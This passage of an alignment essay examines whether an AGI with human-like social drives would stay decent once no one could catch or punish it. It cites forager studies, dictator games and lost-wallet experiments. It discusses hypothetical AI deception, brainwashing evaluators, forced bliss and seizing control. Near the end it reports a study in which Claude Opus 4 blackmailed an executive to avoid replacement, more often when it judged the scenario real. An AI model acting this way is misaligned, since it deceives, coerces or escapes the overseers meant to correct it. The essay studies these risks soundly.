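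Boehm presents this as a set of hypotheses, and no one can observe the first time a band turned on a bully. Recent research on living foragers supports the part about self-interest. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, trace relative equality among foragers largely to people's concern for their own status, resources and independence. People demand a share of what others have, put down those who act superior, and move away from camps they dislike. But even the most egalitarian groups are unequal in some respect, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*.

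*Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026) gives some idea of how people share when nobody is there to make demands. Researchers interviewed 117 adults from the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, privately and away from camp, and let each of them divide food with an unnamed campmate. Some began with more than the campmate and some with less, and they could give or take food. Many tolerated inequality as long as it benefited them. The stakes were only food, and it is easier to keep food from an unnamed campmate than from a hungry relative. Still, this is what one would expect if sharing in camp depends partly on people asking for their share.

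Almost everything that limits a human bully would be weaker against a superhuman agent. Zeng and colleagues note that dominant individuals have to restrain themselves more when they benefit from their subordinates' presence and when those subordinates have somewhere better to go. An agent that did not need people would lose nothing if they left, and if its power covered the whole planet, they would have nowhere to go. People could still form a coalition of billions, but a coalition works only if it is stronger than the bully. They would also have to plan their resistance at human speed and in human language, and the agent might be listening.

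### Why the drives evolved, and what they do now

The conditions under which decency is advantageous may explain why social drives evolved, but they do not determine what those drives make someone want now. Wanting approval for its own sake even had an evolutionary advantage. A perfect planner could seek approval only when it was useful, but people are poor planners, especially when young, and someone who had to keep working out whether being liked was worthwhile would make serious mistakes. Similarly, people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know that injuries are harmful. A built-in wish for approval avoids such mistakes, though it sometimes makes people care what others think when it does them no good.

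Boehm's account can support the optimists. He proposes that once bands could punish bullies and freeloaders, natural selection began to favour altruistic traits, because generous people no longer lost out so badly to selfish ones. Punishment would then have helped create a generosity that is distinct from fear of punishment. A superhuman agent that inherited this generosity could stay generous even if no one could punish it.

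But evolution may also have made the drives sensitive to power. An ancestor who was equally considerate to everyone would have done worse than one who was especially considerate to people who could help or harm them. Byrnes's mechanism is compatible with this, because bodily arousal scales the reward, and arousal probably depends in part on what the other person could do for us or to us. If designers copied that dependence, an agent with nothing to hope for or fear from humans might hardly react to them. Designers who knew about the problem could remove the dependence and set the strength of the reaction themselves, but they would have to find the dependence first.

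### The thought of being caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks whether his own honesty depends on the chance of getting caught. He thinks he is more scrupulous than most people. When he feels tempted to say something false, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which deters him.

He then debates what this means with an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. The pessimist points out that people picture getting caught only because it is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies so unlikely to be discovered that the idea of getting caught would make no more sense than "a static spinning spherical octagon". Without that picture, nothing would hold it back. On this reading, Approval Reward can produce some cooperation among people of comparable power, because they can catch and shame one another,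 but it cannot make a superintelligence be nice to humans.

The optimist asks Byrnes to look at his feelings more carefully. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind, but when he is confident that he is right, he will happily contradict someone in public, knowing that they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, he would dread the contradiction more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears failing to meet that standard, in private as well as in public.

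This is a good argument because it compares cases in which the two explanations predict different things. But it relies on one man's report of his own feelings, and Byrnes allows that he may not be typical. It also doesn't rule out the influence of other people. He might dread a harmless exposure because years of more harmful ones taught him to, and he may have needed an audience to develop his pride even if he doesn't need one to feel it now.

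Byrnes's pessimist thinks that people's pride has to be refreshed by real experiences of winning approval and getting caught, and that people start behaving badly without them. The optimist hopes that designers could find whatever creates this need and adjust it. The pessimist doubts it because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If designers let an agent's gut reactions keep changing with experience, an agent that lied a little and never suffered for it might gradually stop feeling the flash of shame, since a prediction that keeps failing tends to weaken. Pausing some of that learning would leave the agent with gut reactions that no longer suited a changed world. Byrnes leans towards letting the learning continue, as it does in people.

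The desire-first route to honesty might reduce the problem, since an agent can enjoy understanding things without any reward from humans. But an agent can also understand the world while lying about it, so this route would work only if the agent's love of truth kept leading it to tell the truth.

Both of Byrnes's imaginary debaters could agree that the fear of getting caught is a poor substitute for decency. A ruthless agent with that fear would wait until it had a really good plan. A commenter on his post was more hopeful about caution, arguing that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power, whatever else it wanted, as long as cooperation was more likely to work out than rebellion. This bargain could be useful while humans still had some power, but that condition becomes harder to meet as rebellion becomes safer.

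### How strong the inner motive must be

A simple inequality, made up for illustration and not drawn from any of these authors, helps to show what the optimists need. Suppose that an agent could gain *g* by behaving badly. Let *v* be the strength of its own wish to behave well, *p* the chance that someone will catch it, and *S* the cost to it of the punishment. All but *p* are in the same units. It behaves well if

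*v* + *pS* ≥ *g*.

Suppose an agent has no wish to behave well, so *v* = 0. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, a punishment of 50 and a possible gain of 10, the expected punishment, *pS*, is 15, which exceeds the gain, so it behaves well. If the same agent becomes so capable that its chance of being caught falls to one in ten thousand and its possible gain rises to 1,000, the expected punishment is only 0.005, and the agent will behave well only if *v* is at least 999.995. To deter it by punishment alone, humans would have to threaten a loss of ten million, when they could probably no longer punish it at all.

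Greater power lowers *p* and *S* while raising *g*, so a powerful agent stays decent only if its inner motive is strong enough. An agent with a *v* of 100 would behave well while it was weak, and its conscience would be real, but it would still give way when the gain reached 1,000. The optimist's examples show that people have such motives, but seldom show how much temptation those motives could withstand. Experiments on people who are unobserved or given power, and the records of rulers with few checks on them, give more direct evidence of that.

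The wish to behave well might grow along with the temptation. Most people would feel worse about betraying a friend for a fortune than about telling him a fib to get out of dinner, if the betrayal did him correspondingly more harm. Suppose that the wish, *v*, is always 90 per cent of the gain, *g*. With a gain of 10, *v* is 9, and the 15 from punishment is more than enough to make the agent behave well. With a gain of 1,000, *v* is 900, and the agent misbehaves. When punishment adds almost nothing, the wish has to match the gain almost completely, however large the gain becomes.

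The wish also has to last. If its strength started at 1,000 and fell by 5 per cent with every untroubled year, it would be about 6 after a century of such years.

Designers could instead try to change the other side of the inequality. An agent that cared about people would see less gain in a plan that hurt them, so compassion would reduce *g* for many kinds of bad behaviour. But it could increase *g* for others. An agent that badly wanted to end disease might see an enormous gain in deceiving the people who were slowing it down, and the more it cared about patients, the larger that gain would seem.

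Designers would find it hard to tell from an agent's early conduct whether they had succeeded. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, a punishment of 50 and a gain of 10, an agent with a *v* of zero behaves exactly like one with a *v* of 1,000. To tell them apart, designers would have to offer the agent a very large gain and convince it that nobody would find out. Making the offer real would be unsafe, and a sufficiently clever agent might realise that a fake offer was a test.

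## The case that it depends on which drives are built in, and how strongly

Byrnes's position lies between these two cases. He thinks an agent could have motives that hold even when nobody can stop or punish it, but he expects such motives only from certain designs. Whether the agent stayed benign would depend on which drives its designers copied, what it came to take pride in, and how strong each desire was. He is not confident that anyone will get this right. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he hates his favourite plan, expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse.

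### What each drive does alone

Sympathy Reward responds to how people feel, regardless of what they have chosen. An AGI with no other social drive would prefer plans that produced more pleasure, and would treat a person's refusal only as an obstacle. It might strap people to tables and drug them, or go further. Because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, it might get rid of them and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material arranged to feel as much pleasure as matter can.

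Some moral philosophers would be less shocked by hedonium than most people would be. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, notes that people often present the theory as an ideal of sympathy. A utilitarian who counted only pleasure would struggle to explain what was wrong with hedonium. Byrnes grants that it is not the worst possible future, but he wants one with friendship, adventure and variety, and thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

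Byrnes does not know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal as complicated as whatever people would want if they knew more, even though that would be a better goal than pleasure. His ideas work only for simpler targets, such as a concrete outcome, something the program can check immediately, or people's feelings. He would therefore keep the crude drive and add something to oppose it.

A wish for admiration fails in a different way, which depends on when the agent wants the admiration. If it wants people to be pleased immediately, it will flatter them. *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's essay on Approval Reward, gives the example of bringing Zoe good news and enjoying her happiness. That enjoyment would be the same if the news were false, as long as Zoe believed it.

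An agent that wants people to admire it in the long run has a reason to change them. People already do this in a mild way. Byrnes observes that someone whose friends disapprove of his interests may lose touch with them and make new friends who think his interests are cool. Powerful people surround themselves with flunkies because it feels nice. Some of those flunkies may have been quite independent before they got the job, but Approval Reward makes people especially eager to please someone important. Powerful people can therefore choose their admirers and also change them without planning to. An agent that could edit brains could change people far more thoroughly.

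Having both drives would not stop the agent from drugging everyone into bliss and rewiring them to adore it, because that would completely satisfy both. To rule that out, the agent needs a desire about how it behaves. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can supply this as well, in the form of pride.

### How pride could restrain sympathy

Pride works through an imagined audience, as with the boy who owned up to breaking a window. Byrnes gives another example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex is proud of his honesty and admires Hugh, who also prizes honesty. Alex could trick the real Hugh into approving of him, but he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he will drop it unless another desire outweighs that imagined disapproval.

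Byrnes takes the underlying idea from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who proposed building "approval-directed agents", and follows Abram Demski's account of what such agents are meant to avoid. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a human evaluator has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. If the agent instead judges each plan by what the evaluator, as he is today, would think of it, a plan to brainwash him gets a low rating because it would horrify him, even though he would rate it highly once it had worked.

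The same mechanism could protect an unhappy man who has refused treatment. An AGI with strong sympathy would be drawn to drugging him anyway, because he would feel much better and be grateful afterwards. But if the AGI also pictured someone it admired watching it hold him down, the plan would immediately become unpleasant to think about. Byrnes suspects that many people turn their attention to how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing. In *Social drives 1*, he says that when sympathy pushes people to override someone's wishes, Approval Reward usually outweighs the sympathy.

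Pride does not always restrain sympathy. Byrnes lists lobotomies, operations that cut connections in the frontal lobes of the brain, among the things sympathy has led people to do. António Egas Moniz, who introduced the operation, shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. A young surgeon who admired the leaders of his profession could have felt proud of performing it, so his wish for approval would have reinforced his sympathy. Pride can keep an agent from forcing bliss on people only if those it admires would object.

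The imagined judge may also not understand the plan. Demski worried that such a judge would be limited by what the real human knows. Byrnes illustrates the problem with a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented phrase that means nothing to the human supervisor. Similarly, if an agent invented new ways of altering minds, its imagined Hugh might have no reaction to plans that used them, even though those plans would most need one.

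A commenter on the post raised a related objection, that no feedback would correct imagined approval if it departed from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was studying a human behavior, not offering a plan for building safe AGI. He pointed out that at least a few people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. A brain can therefore do this, and he hopes to learn how. That is a good reason to study the mechanism, but it does not answer the objection.

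### How the restraint could wear away

Suppose an agent is too proud to break human norms but badly wants people to feel pleasure. It might begin by offering a mild mood implant to dying patients who ask for one, and few people would object. After ten years, healthy people are asking for implants too. After thirty, a parent who refuses one for a depressed child seems negligent. The agent never breaks the norms of the day, yet people end up in a state of permanent bliss that would have horrified them at the start.

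Byrnes compares this worry to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem in AI safety. If designers block an agent's preferred plan, the agent may find the most similar plan they forgot to block. His imaginary pessimist adds that the agent could change the norms without intending to. A desire for more pleasure always pushes in the same direction, while norms are vague and depend on people the agent can influence, so small changes could add up.

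Byrnes's imaginary optimist replies that a far-sighted agent would notice the drift and object to it. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem insoluble in principle, but he still thinks it could happen in practice.

A superhuman agent would probably notice the change in norms easily, but whether it would object depends on what it takes pride in. If it is proud of following whatever norms people currently have, it will accept the new norms as readily as the old ones. If it is attached to the norms it started with, it will resist forced bliss but might also resist moral progress. It would be better for the agent to dislike pushing people's norms in a direction that suits its own desires. It could then let people change their minds about mood implants while taking care not to persuade them.

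Foresight also brings a danger. Pride was supposed to be safer than sympathy because it was about the agent's conduct. But an agent that worries about human culture a century from now also has a consequentialist desire, and so a reason to use any means that work. It might censor films that made mood implants look attractive. Byrnes's pessimist accuses the optimist of wanting an agent that cares about the distant future but is still as safe as one that cares only about its own conduct.

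The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces both kinds of desire. People think of their lives as stories, and want both to behave well now and to have been a force for good overall. An agent with this attitude might see censorship as a shameful episode even if the story ended well. This plausibly describes many decent people. But the pessimist is right that the two aims sometimes conflict, and wanting a good story does not determine which one the agent will put first.

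### Two ways to become proud of honesty

What the agent took pride in would depend partly on whether designers shaped its pride through people it admires (the person-first route) or through something it already enjoys (the desire-first route).

An advantage of the person-first route is that designers could choose whom the agent admires, using software that recognises people in video. Parents have no such control over their teenagers. The people someone admires can also deeply affect what he wants to be like. Byrnes imagines a person who likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire solitary walks and look down on reading, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as an addiction. If his friends were bookish, he would see them the other way round. His friends' opinions affect what he uses willpower to do and how he would change himself if he could.

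Making the AGI admire someone honest, such as Hugh, may not be enough to make it honest. Suppose that Hugh praises it a hundred times, and that it seemed honest every time but was actually honest only ninety times. Seeming honest then predicts praise better than being honest does, so an agent that learns to want whatever best predicts its reward will learn to want to seem honest. Any honest answers that annoyed Hugh and earned no praise would strengthen the lesson.

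If an agent learned to be sincerely honest before it learned to merely seem honest, designers might be able to preserve its sincerity by stopping some of its learning at the right moment. Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order, because he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn.

This is consistent with the story of Alex, who resisted the temptation to trick Hugh. Alex already took pride in honesty when the story began. His case illustrates what such pride can do, but designers would still need a reliable way to produce it.

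The innate dislike of confusion that starts the desire-first route would not make an agent any safer by itself, because even a ruthless agent wants to understand the world to get what it wants. The dislike has to lead to pride in being honest and clear with other people. That could happen through admiration for people who share the agent's tastes, as it did with Bob and wine.

Byrnes also suggests that the agent's own enjoyment might affect how it feels about sharing. He describes a made-up but typical conversation with a nerdy eight-year-old he knows, who begs Byrnes to watch him beat a video game boss. Byrnes says he doesn't care, watches anyway, and says he still doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. The boy finds the victory exciting, so sharing it feels good even though his audience is bored.

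This could be a valuable trait in a powerful agent. A child who needed real applause might bribe or bully people into clapping, but this boy has no need to. Byrnes once thought the effect came from a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a very intelligent agent would soon correct. He now suspects that it comes from some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts and requires no false belief, in which case it would be more likely to last. He is still quite uncertain and thinks the question is very important to settle.

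The trait's drawback is that the boy pays little attention to what his audience wants. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that a similar confusion can make someone want to put other people in situations that he would enjoy but they would not. An agent that loved hard facts might tell a dying man his exact chances because it would want to know them in his place. So the desire-first route might produce honesty without enough respect for people's choices. Byrnes would keep some desire for real people's approval in the design, even though it encourages flattery, partly because it can also support things such as respect for democratic fairness.

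The feeling of understanding can also mislead. A conspiracy theory may be thrilling because everything suddenly seems to fit. An agent with a strong desire for that feeling might settle for an elegant but false theory, although it should become confused again whenever the theory's predictions failed.

Byrnes calls the agent he has in mind a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous superintelligences, and discuss the options with people. He prefers this to an agent that takes pride in being a helpful assistant, because most people do not think it is kind or helpful to keep disagreeing with someone. An agent proud of being helpful might therefore tell people what they want to hear.

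Giving advice demands less of an agent's values than deciding the future alone. But the nerd AGI could probably talk people into almost anything, and Byrnes admits that it might decide to take control itself. He thinks it would do so if it cared too much about the future, and would not concentrate on what mattered if it cared too little. He tentatively expects that some level of concern avoids both problems, because some humans seem to have found it, but those humans never had the option of taking over the world.

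### Leaving out spite

The simplest way to leave out the two hostile drives would be to keep the "friend or enemy" setting always at "friend". The agent would then never enjoy someone's suffering just because it saw that person as an enemy. Byrnes does not worry that such an agent would fail to fight bullies, because it would sympathise with their victims and could work out that stopping the bullies would help.

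Some people doubt that friendliness can be separated from hostility so neatly. Nautilus' *No, You Can’t Feel Sorry for Everyone* claims that love for one's own group and hatred of outsiders have the same neurobiological basis and evolved together, so eliminating the hatred might weaken the love. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment* suspected that the processes that create allies also create enemies, and that a system would resist attempts to separate the two more as it became more capable.

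The fact that friendly and hostile drives evolved together is weak evidence about whether a programmer could separate them. Byrnes guesses that the brain represents friend and enemy with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, much as separate groups are active when an animal is hungry and when it is full. If he is right, designers could copy one group's effects without the other's. But nobody has found these neurons, and the idea of a single friend-or-enemy setting may be too simple. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that someone can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing him. Byrnes answered a similar question about "frenemies" by saying that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to.

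Byrnes is more concerned that removing spite could damage sympathy itself. In his model, people respond to another person's feelings using associations learned from their own. An agent that had never felt spite might therefore misread a spiteful person, and leaving out any other major emotion could cause similar trouble. He suggests designers might have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. They might instead be able to find the agent's concepts of human emotions and label them directly, so that it wouldn't need to have felt them.

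In Byrnes's model, a desire fades once nothing rewards it, so an agent trained with a temporary spite drive should eventually lose any grudges it formed. But its ability to recognise spite in people might fade too.

A permanently friendly agent could also be easy to exploit. Byrnes points out that people can manipulate anyone who cares about their well-being by displaying the right emotions. A spite-free agent might recognise that a weeping fraudster was lying, but would still find his distress unpleasant if it believed any of it was real.

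Removing spite would not remove every motive for cruelty either. In a reply to a commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines that Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. When Carol gets angry with Ella for wearing the wrong jeans, Doris can infer that Carol shares her taste, and Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval. Carol might punish Ella without feeling much anger. An agent without spite could do the same to please someone it admired, unless its sympathy for its victim was strong enough to stop it.

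### How much sympathy is enough?

Byrnes's optimist argues that there must be some suitable strength for Sympathy Reward. An arbitrarily strong one would make the agent force bliss on everyone and an arbitrarily weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between should do something important without overwhelming the agent's other desires. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but says the argument isn't airtight and isn't much help unless someone knows the right setting.

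A small example with invented numbers, which do not come from Byrnes, illustrates how the argument can fail. Suppose that an agent gives each option a score of

*w* × pleasure + virtue,

where *w* is the strength of its sympathy, "pleasure" is how much pleasure the option gives people, and "virtue" is how proud the agent would be of choosing it. Idling scores slightly higher on virtue than ordinary help, because even welcome help interferes a little in people's lives. The last three columns give the total score for three values of *w*.

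| Option | Pleasure | Virtue | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Ordinary help | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 13 | 20 |
| Forced bliss | 100 | −50 | −45 | −20 | 50 |
| Forced bliss with more power | 1,000 | −50 | 0 | 250 | 950 |

At first, only the top three options are available. Help beats idling when 10*w* + 10 is greater than 11, so *w* must be above 0.1. It beats forced bliss when 10*w* + 10 is greater than 100*w* − 50, so *w* must also be below about 0.67. Between those limits, the agent helps, as the optimist expected.

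Now suppose the agent becomes powerful enough to produce ten times as much pleasure by force, so the last row replaces the one above it. The agent now prefers helping to forced bliss only if *w* is below about 0.06, but it still prefers helping to idling only if *w* is above 0.1. No value of *w* satisfies both conditions, so as the designers increased *w* from zero, the agent would go straight from idling to forced bliss.

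A gamble with a 99 per cent chance of idling and a 1 per cent chance of the more powerful forced bliss shows why. Its average pleasure is 10, the same as for ordinary help, but its average virtue is 10.39, compared with 10 for help. The gamble therefore has a higher average score than help whatever the value of *w*. At least one of idling and forced bliss must then also score higher than help, so help never comes first, even though it may be a sensible compromise.

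Greater power would probably make ordinary help more effective. If help also produced ten times as much pleasure, its values would be (100, 10), and help would win for *w* between 0.01 and about 0.067. Some settings would again be suitable, but none would fall within the original range of 0.1 to 0.67. Designers who chose 0.3 because it worked well in the laboratory would have built an agent that forced bliss on people once it became more powerful.

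Sympathy might also be hard to adjust separately. Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit, so turning down the whole circuit would also weaken the pride that is supposed to restrain sympathy. Designers could try to change the balance through the agent's experience. Byrnes suggests that watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since the people in them are not thinking about the agent, whereas live conversation would let people judge it. More conversation might therefore strengthen its pride, but this is much cruder than choosing a number.

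An optimist can object that enough pleasure need not outweigh virtue. Most people would not drug a friend against his will for any amount of pleasure, and the agent's pride might likewise rule out forced bliss completely. If it did, the agent would help in the original example whenever *w* was above 0.1, and greater power would make no difference.

A veto works only if the agent recognises what it is supposed to forbid. The gradual spread of mood implants might never trigger one, since people were asking for them at each stage. A veto on anything with the slightest chance of overriding someone's wishes would leave the agent idle, because almost every useful action carries some such risk. Designers would therefore have to allow risk up to some threshold, and an agent with strong sympathy would have a reason to persuade itself that its favourite plans fell below it.

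The agent's dislike of a bad action might instead grow with the stakes. Suppose the virtue score for forced bliss is always minus half the pleasure it produces. The original values stay at (100, −50), but the more powerful version becomes (1,000, −500). Help, still at (10, 10), now wins for *w* between 0.1 and about 0.52. If *w* is 0.5 or lower, forced bliss can never win, however much pleasure it produces.

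For pride to restrain sympathy, it would have to grow with the agent's power, and human feelings may be a poor model for that. People who would be appalled to watch a nurse hold down one struggling patient can read about thousands of forced treatments without feeling thousands of times worse. If an agent inherited that weakness, its sympathy could keep growing with the number of people it could make happy, long after its shame had stopped growing.

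## Experiments on people who are unobserved or given power

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people keep their scruples when no one is watching, and whether those scruples grow stronger as temptation does. None of the volunteers had power close to a superhuman agent's, and most were deciding about small sums of money. But an experimenter can remove the observers while keeping everything else the same, or give one person control over another's pay, and so learn which restraint had been making people behave well.

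### Giving when no one can know

The usual measure of generosity is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who must accept it. In early versions the stranger never learned who the dictator was, but the experimenter did. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that some dictators gave to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or in the hope of being invited to later experiments.

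Their remedy, published in 1994, was a "double-blind" game in which nobody could find out what a dictator had done. Fourteen people in one room each took an unmarked envelope to a cardboard box and opened it inside the box, out of sight. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty slips. Each person kept ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and slips, and left the other ten for a stranger in another room, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A stranger who got only blank paper couldn't be sure that anyone had been selfish, since the envelope might never have held money.

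Of 36 dictators who had money to give, about two-thirds gave nothing, and 84 per cent gave a dollar or less. Two split the money equally, and one gave away $9. Secrecy reduced giving more than anything else the team tried. Only making dictators earn their position by doing well in a quiz came close. Hoffman and her colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from what people think others expect of them, and much less from a private wish to be fair.

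That is roughly what Byrnes's imaginary pessimist would predict, but a third of the dictators gave something even though no one could ever know. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) says that about 40 per cent of dictators shared in a similar game, which Hoffman and two colleagues reported in 1996. The elaborate secrecy may also have suggested to people that the experimenters expected them to be selfish. Such hints affect giving in the dictator game. Far fewer dictators gave money to the stranger when experimenters also let them take it.

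*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover et al., 2017) pooled the evidence on whether a picture of a pair of eyes makes people more generous and found no effect, though several early experiments had found one. This is a small difficulty for any theory in which crude innate face detectors are enough to make people feel watched. The result is probably compatible with Byrnes's account, because in his model the face has to trigger a thought about another person's opinion, and a picture of eyes may not do that.

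### Choosing not to know

People can also hide a selfish act from themselves. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let dictators choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. When dictators knew what the stranger would get, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, a coin toss had already decided whether the $6 option would leave the stranger $1 or $5. Dictators weren't told which, but could find out for free by clicking a button.

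About half of the dictators didn't click to find out whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger. In the games where it did, everyone who had not looked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had looked chose the equal split. Overall, the share choosing the equal split fell to 37 per cent. Many dictators would apparently give up a dollar to avoid knowingly harming someone, but would not check whether their choice did harm.

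The finding has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of them dictators. The new version was double-blind and replaced the button with two folders, so that looking took no more effort than not looking. The share of dictators choosing the equal split fell from 78 per cent to 22 per cent. The groups were tiny, but a much larger analysis also found an effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given the information automatically. That drop is less than half the one in the original experiment, but still substantial.

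This is a problem for the hope that pride will keep a powerful agent honest with itself. Vu and colleagues found evidence that people avoid such facts partly to keep thinking well of themselves, so their pride contributes to the harm. An AGI proud of never hurting anyone could protect its pride in the same way, by never working out what its new factory would do to the village downstream. Byrnes's preferred agent might be less prone to this than people are, because its designers would have given it a strong dislike of confusion, and leaving information unread would bother it. But the dislike would help only if the question occurred to the agent, because it wouldn't be confused about a village it had never thought about.

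### People who do not know they are in a study

Even in a double-blind dictator game, the person dividing the money knows that someone is studying generosity. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) ran the game on people who didn't know they were in a study. Robert Kurzban describes their method in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*. An actor approached someone waiting alone at a bus stop in Las Vegas, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person his leftover $20 in casino chips. A second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the first actor added that the person could split the chips with "that guy" however they liked.

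None of the 60 people in these two versions gave the second actor any chips. In a third version, people at bus stops knew they were in a study, and they shared their chips even though the researcher could not see how they divided them. In laboratory dictator games, almost two-thirds of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 28 per cent of the money, according to the summary *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). Kurzban interprets the experiment to mean that all giving in dictator games is due to people knowing they are in an experiment, though he warns against making too much of one study in one place.

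The warning is justified. A commenter on Decision Science News (2013) objected that the man on the phone was a random stranger, whereas a laboratory partner has also turned up for the experiment and is waiting to be paid. Few people share a windfall with whoever is standing nearby, or think worse of someone who doesn't. Stoop (2012), in *From the lab to the field*, also studied people who did not know they were in an experiment, using envelopes instead of casino chips, and found them just as generous as people who knew.

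*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of this kind, found behaviour more encouraging than generosity with windfalls. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets to employees at hotels, banks, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The assistants said they had found the wallet round the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried off.

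Employees contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets holding $94.15. The rate in those countries rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Members of the public had instead predicted that the rate would fall from 73 to 55 per cent as the money increased, and a sample of leading economists had expected a slight fall.

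Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property laws did not meaningfully change the effect of the money. Employees also weren't returning the wallets and keeping the cash, since the team got back more than 98 per cent of the money in the wallets it collected. People surveyed did not expect a larger reward for returning more money either.

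Cohn and colleagues think employees reported the wallets both because they cared about the owner and because they didn't want to see themselves as thieves. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which matters only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

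This is the best evidence in this section for the optimists. In the earlier inequality, an agent that no one could punish stayed decent only if its wish to behave well kept pace with what it could gain. Among these employees, the wish apparently grew faster than the gain. Sympathy for the owner probably would not have been enough, because most people care more about their own money than about a stranger's. The shame of being a thief seems to have grown fastest, and that is close to what Byrnes calls pride in self-image.

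The amounts were still small. In the three countries with the larger sum, the first $13.45 raised the reporting rate by 15 points, and the next $80.70 raised it by 11. Nobody knows what would happen with a million dollars. As Scientific American pointed out, the study also didn't test people who find wallets on the street. Unlike them, a hotel receptionist is doing a job and has just spoken to someone who saw her take the wallet. Even at the highest rate, more than a quarter of the owners heard nothing. Some employees may have forgotten, but a safety argument about a single powerful agent requires more reliable behavior.

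In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China. Employees emailed owners about as rarely as in the original study, but many who sent no email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. This casts doubt on the original study's comparisons between countries, where the share of employees who sent an email ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. It casts less doubt on the effect of money, which Cohn and colleagues measured within each country.

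Developers of language models have the same difficulty finding out how a system behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed models in a fictional company where blackmailing an executive could save the model from being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that awareness of a test itself makes covert misbehaviour rarer, and the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. These results reveal little about an agent with built-in social drives. A language model learns from an enormous amount of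 human writing, in which people often behave better when someone is watching, and further training then rewards whatever its graders can see. Either could produce the difference without anything like shame. In a brain-like AGI, good conduct would have to come from its reward function, so a language model's behaviour in private is poor evidence for or against copied drives.

### Are the rich less kind?

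Some of the best-known claims about power come from comparing rich and poor people. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) summarises the theory that people with little money have to rely on others, so they pay more attention to them and feel more compassion. If independence made people callous, that would be a reason to worry about AGI with human-derived social instincts.

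*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies supporting the claim in its title. Upper-class people were more likely to break the law while driving, take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the last study, encouraging people to think about the benefits of greed made rich and poor about equally willing to behave badly.

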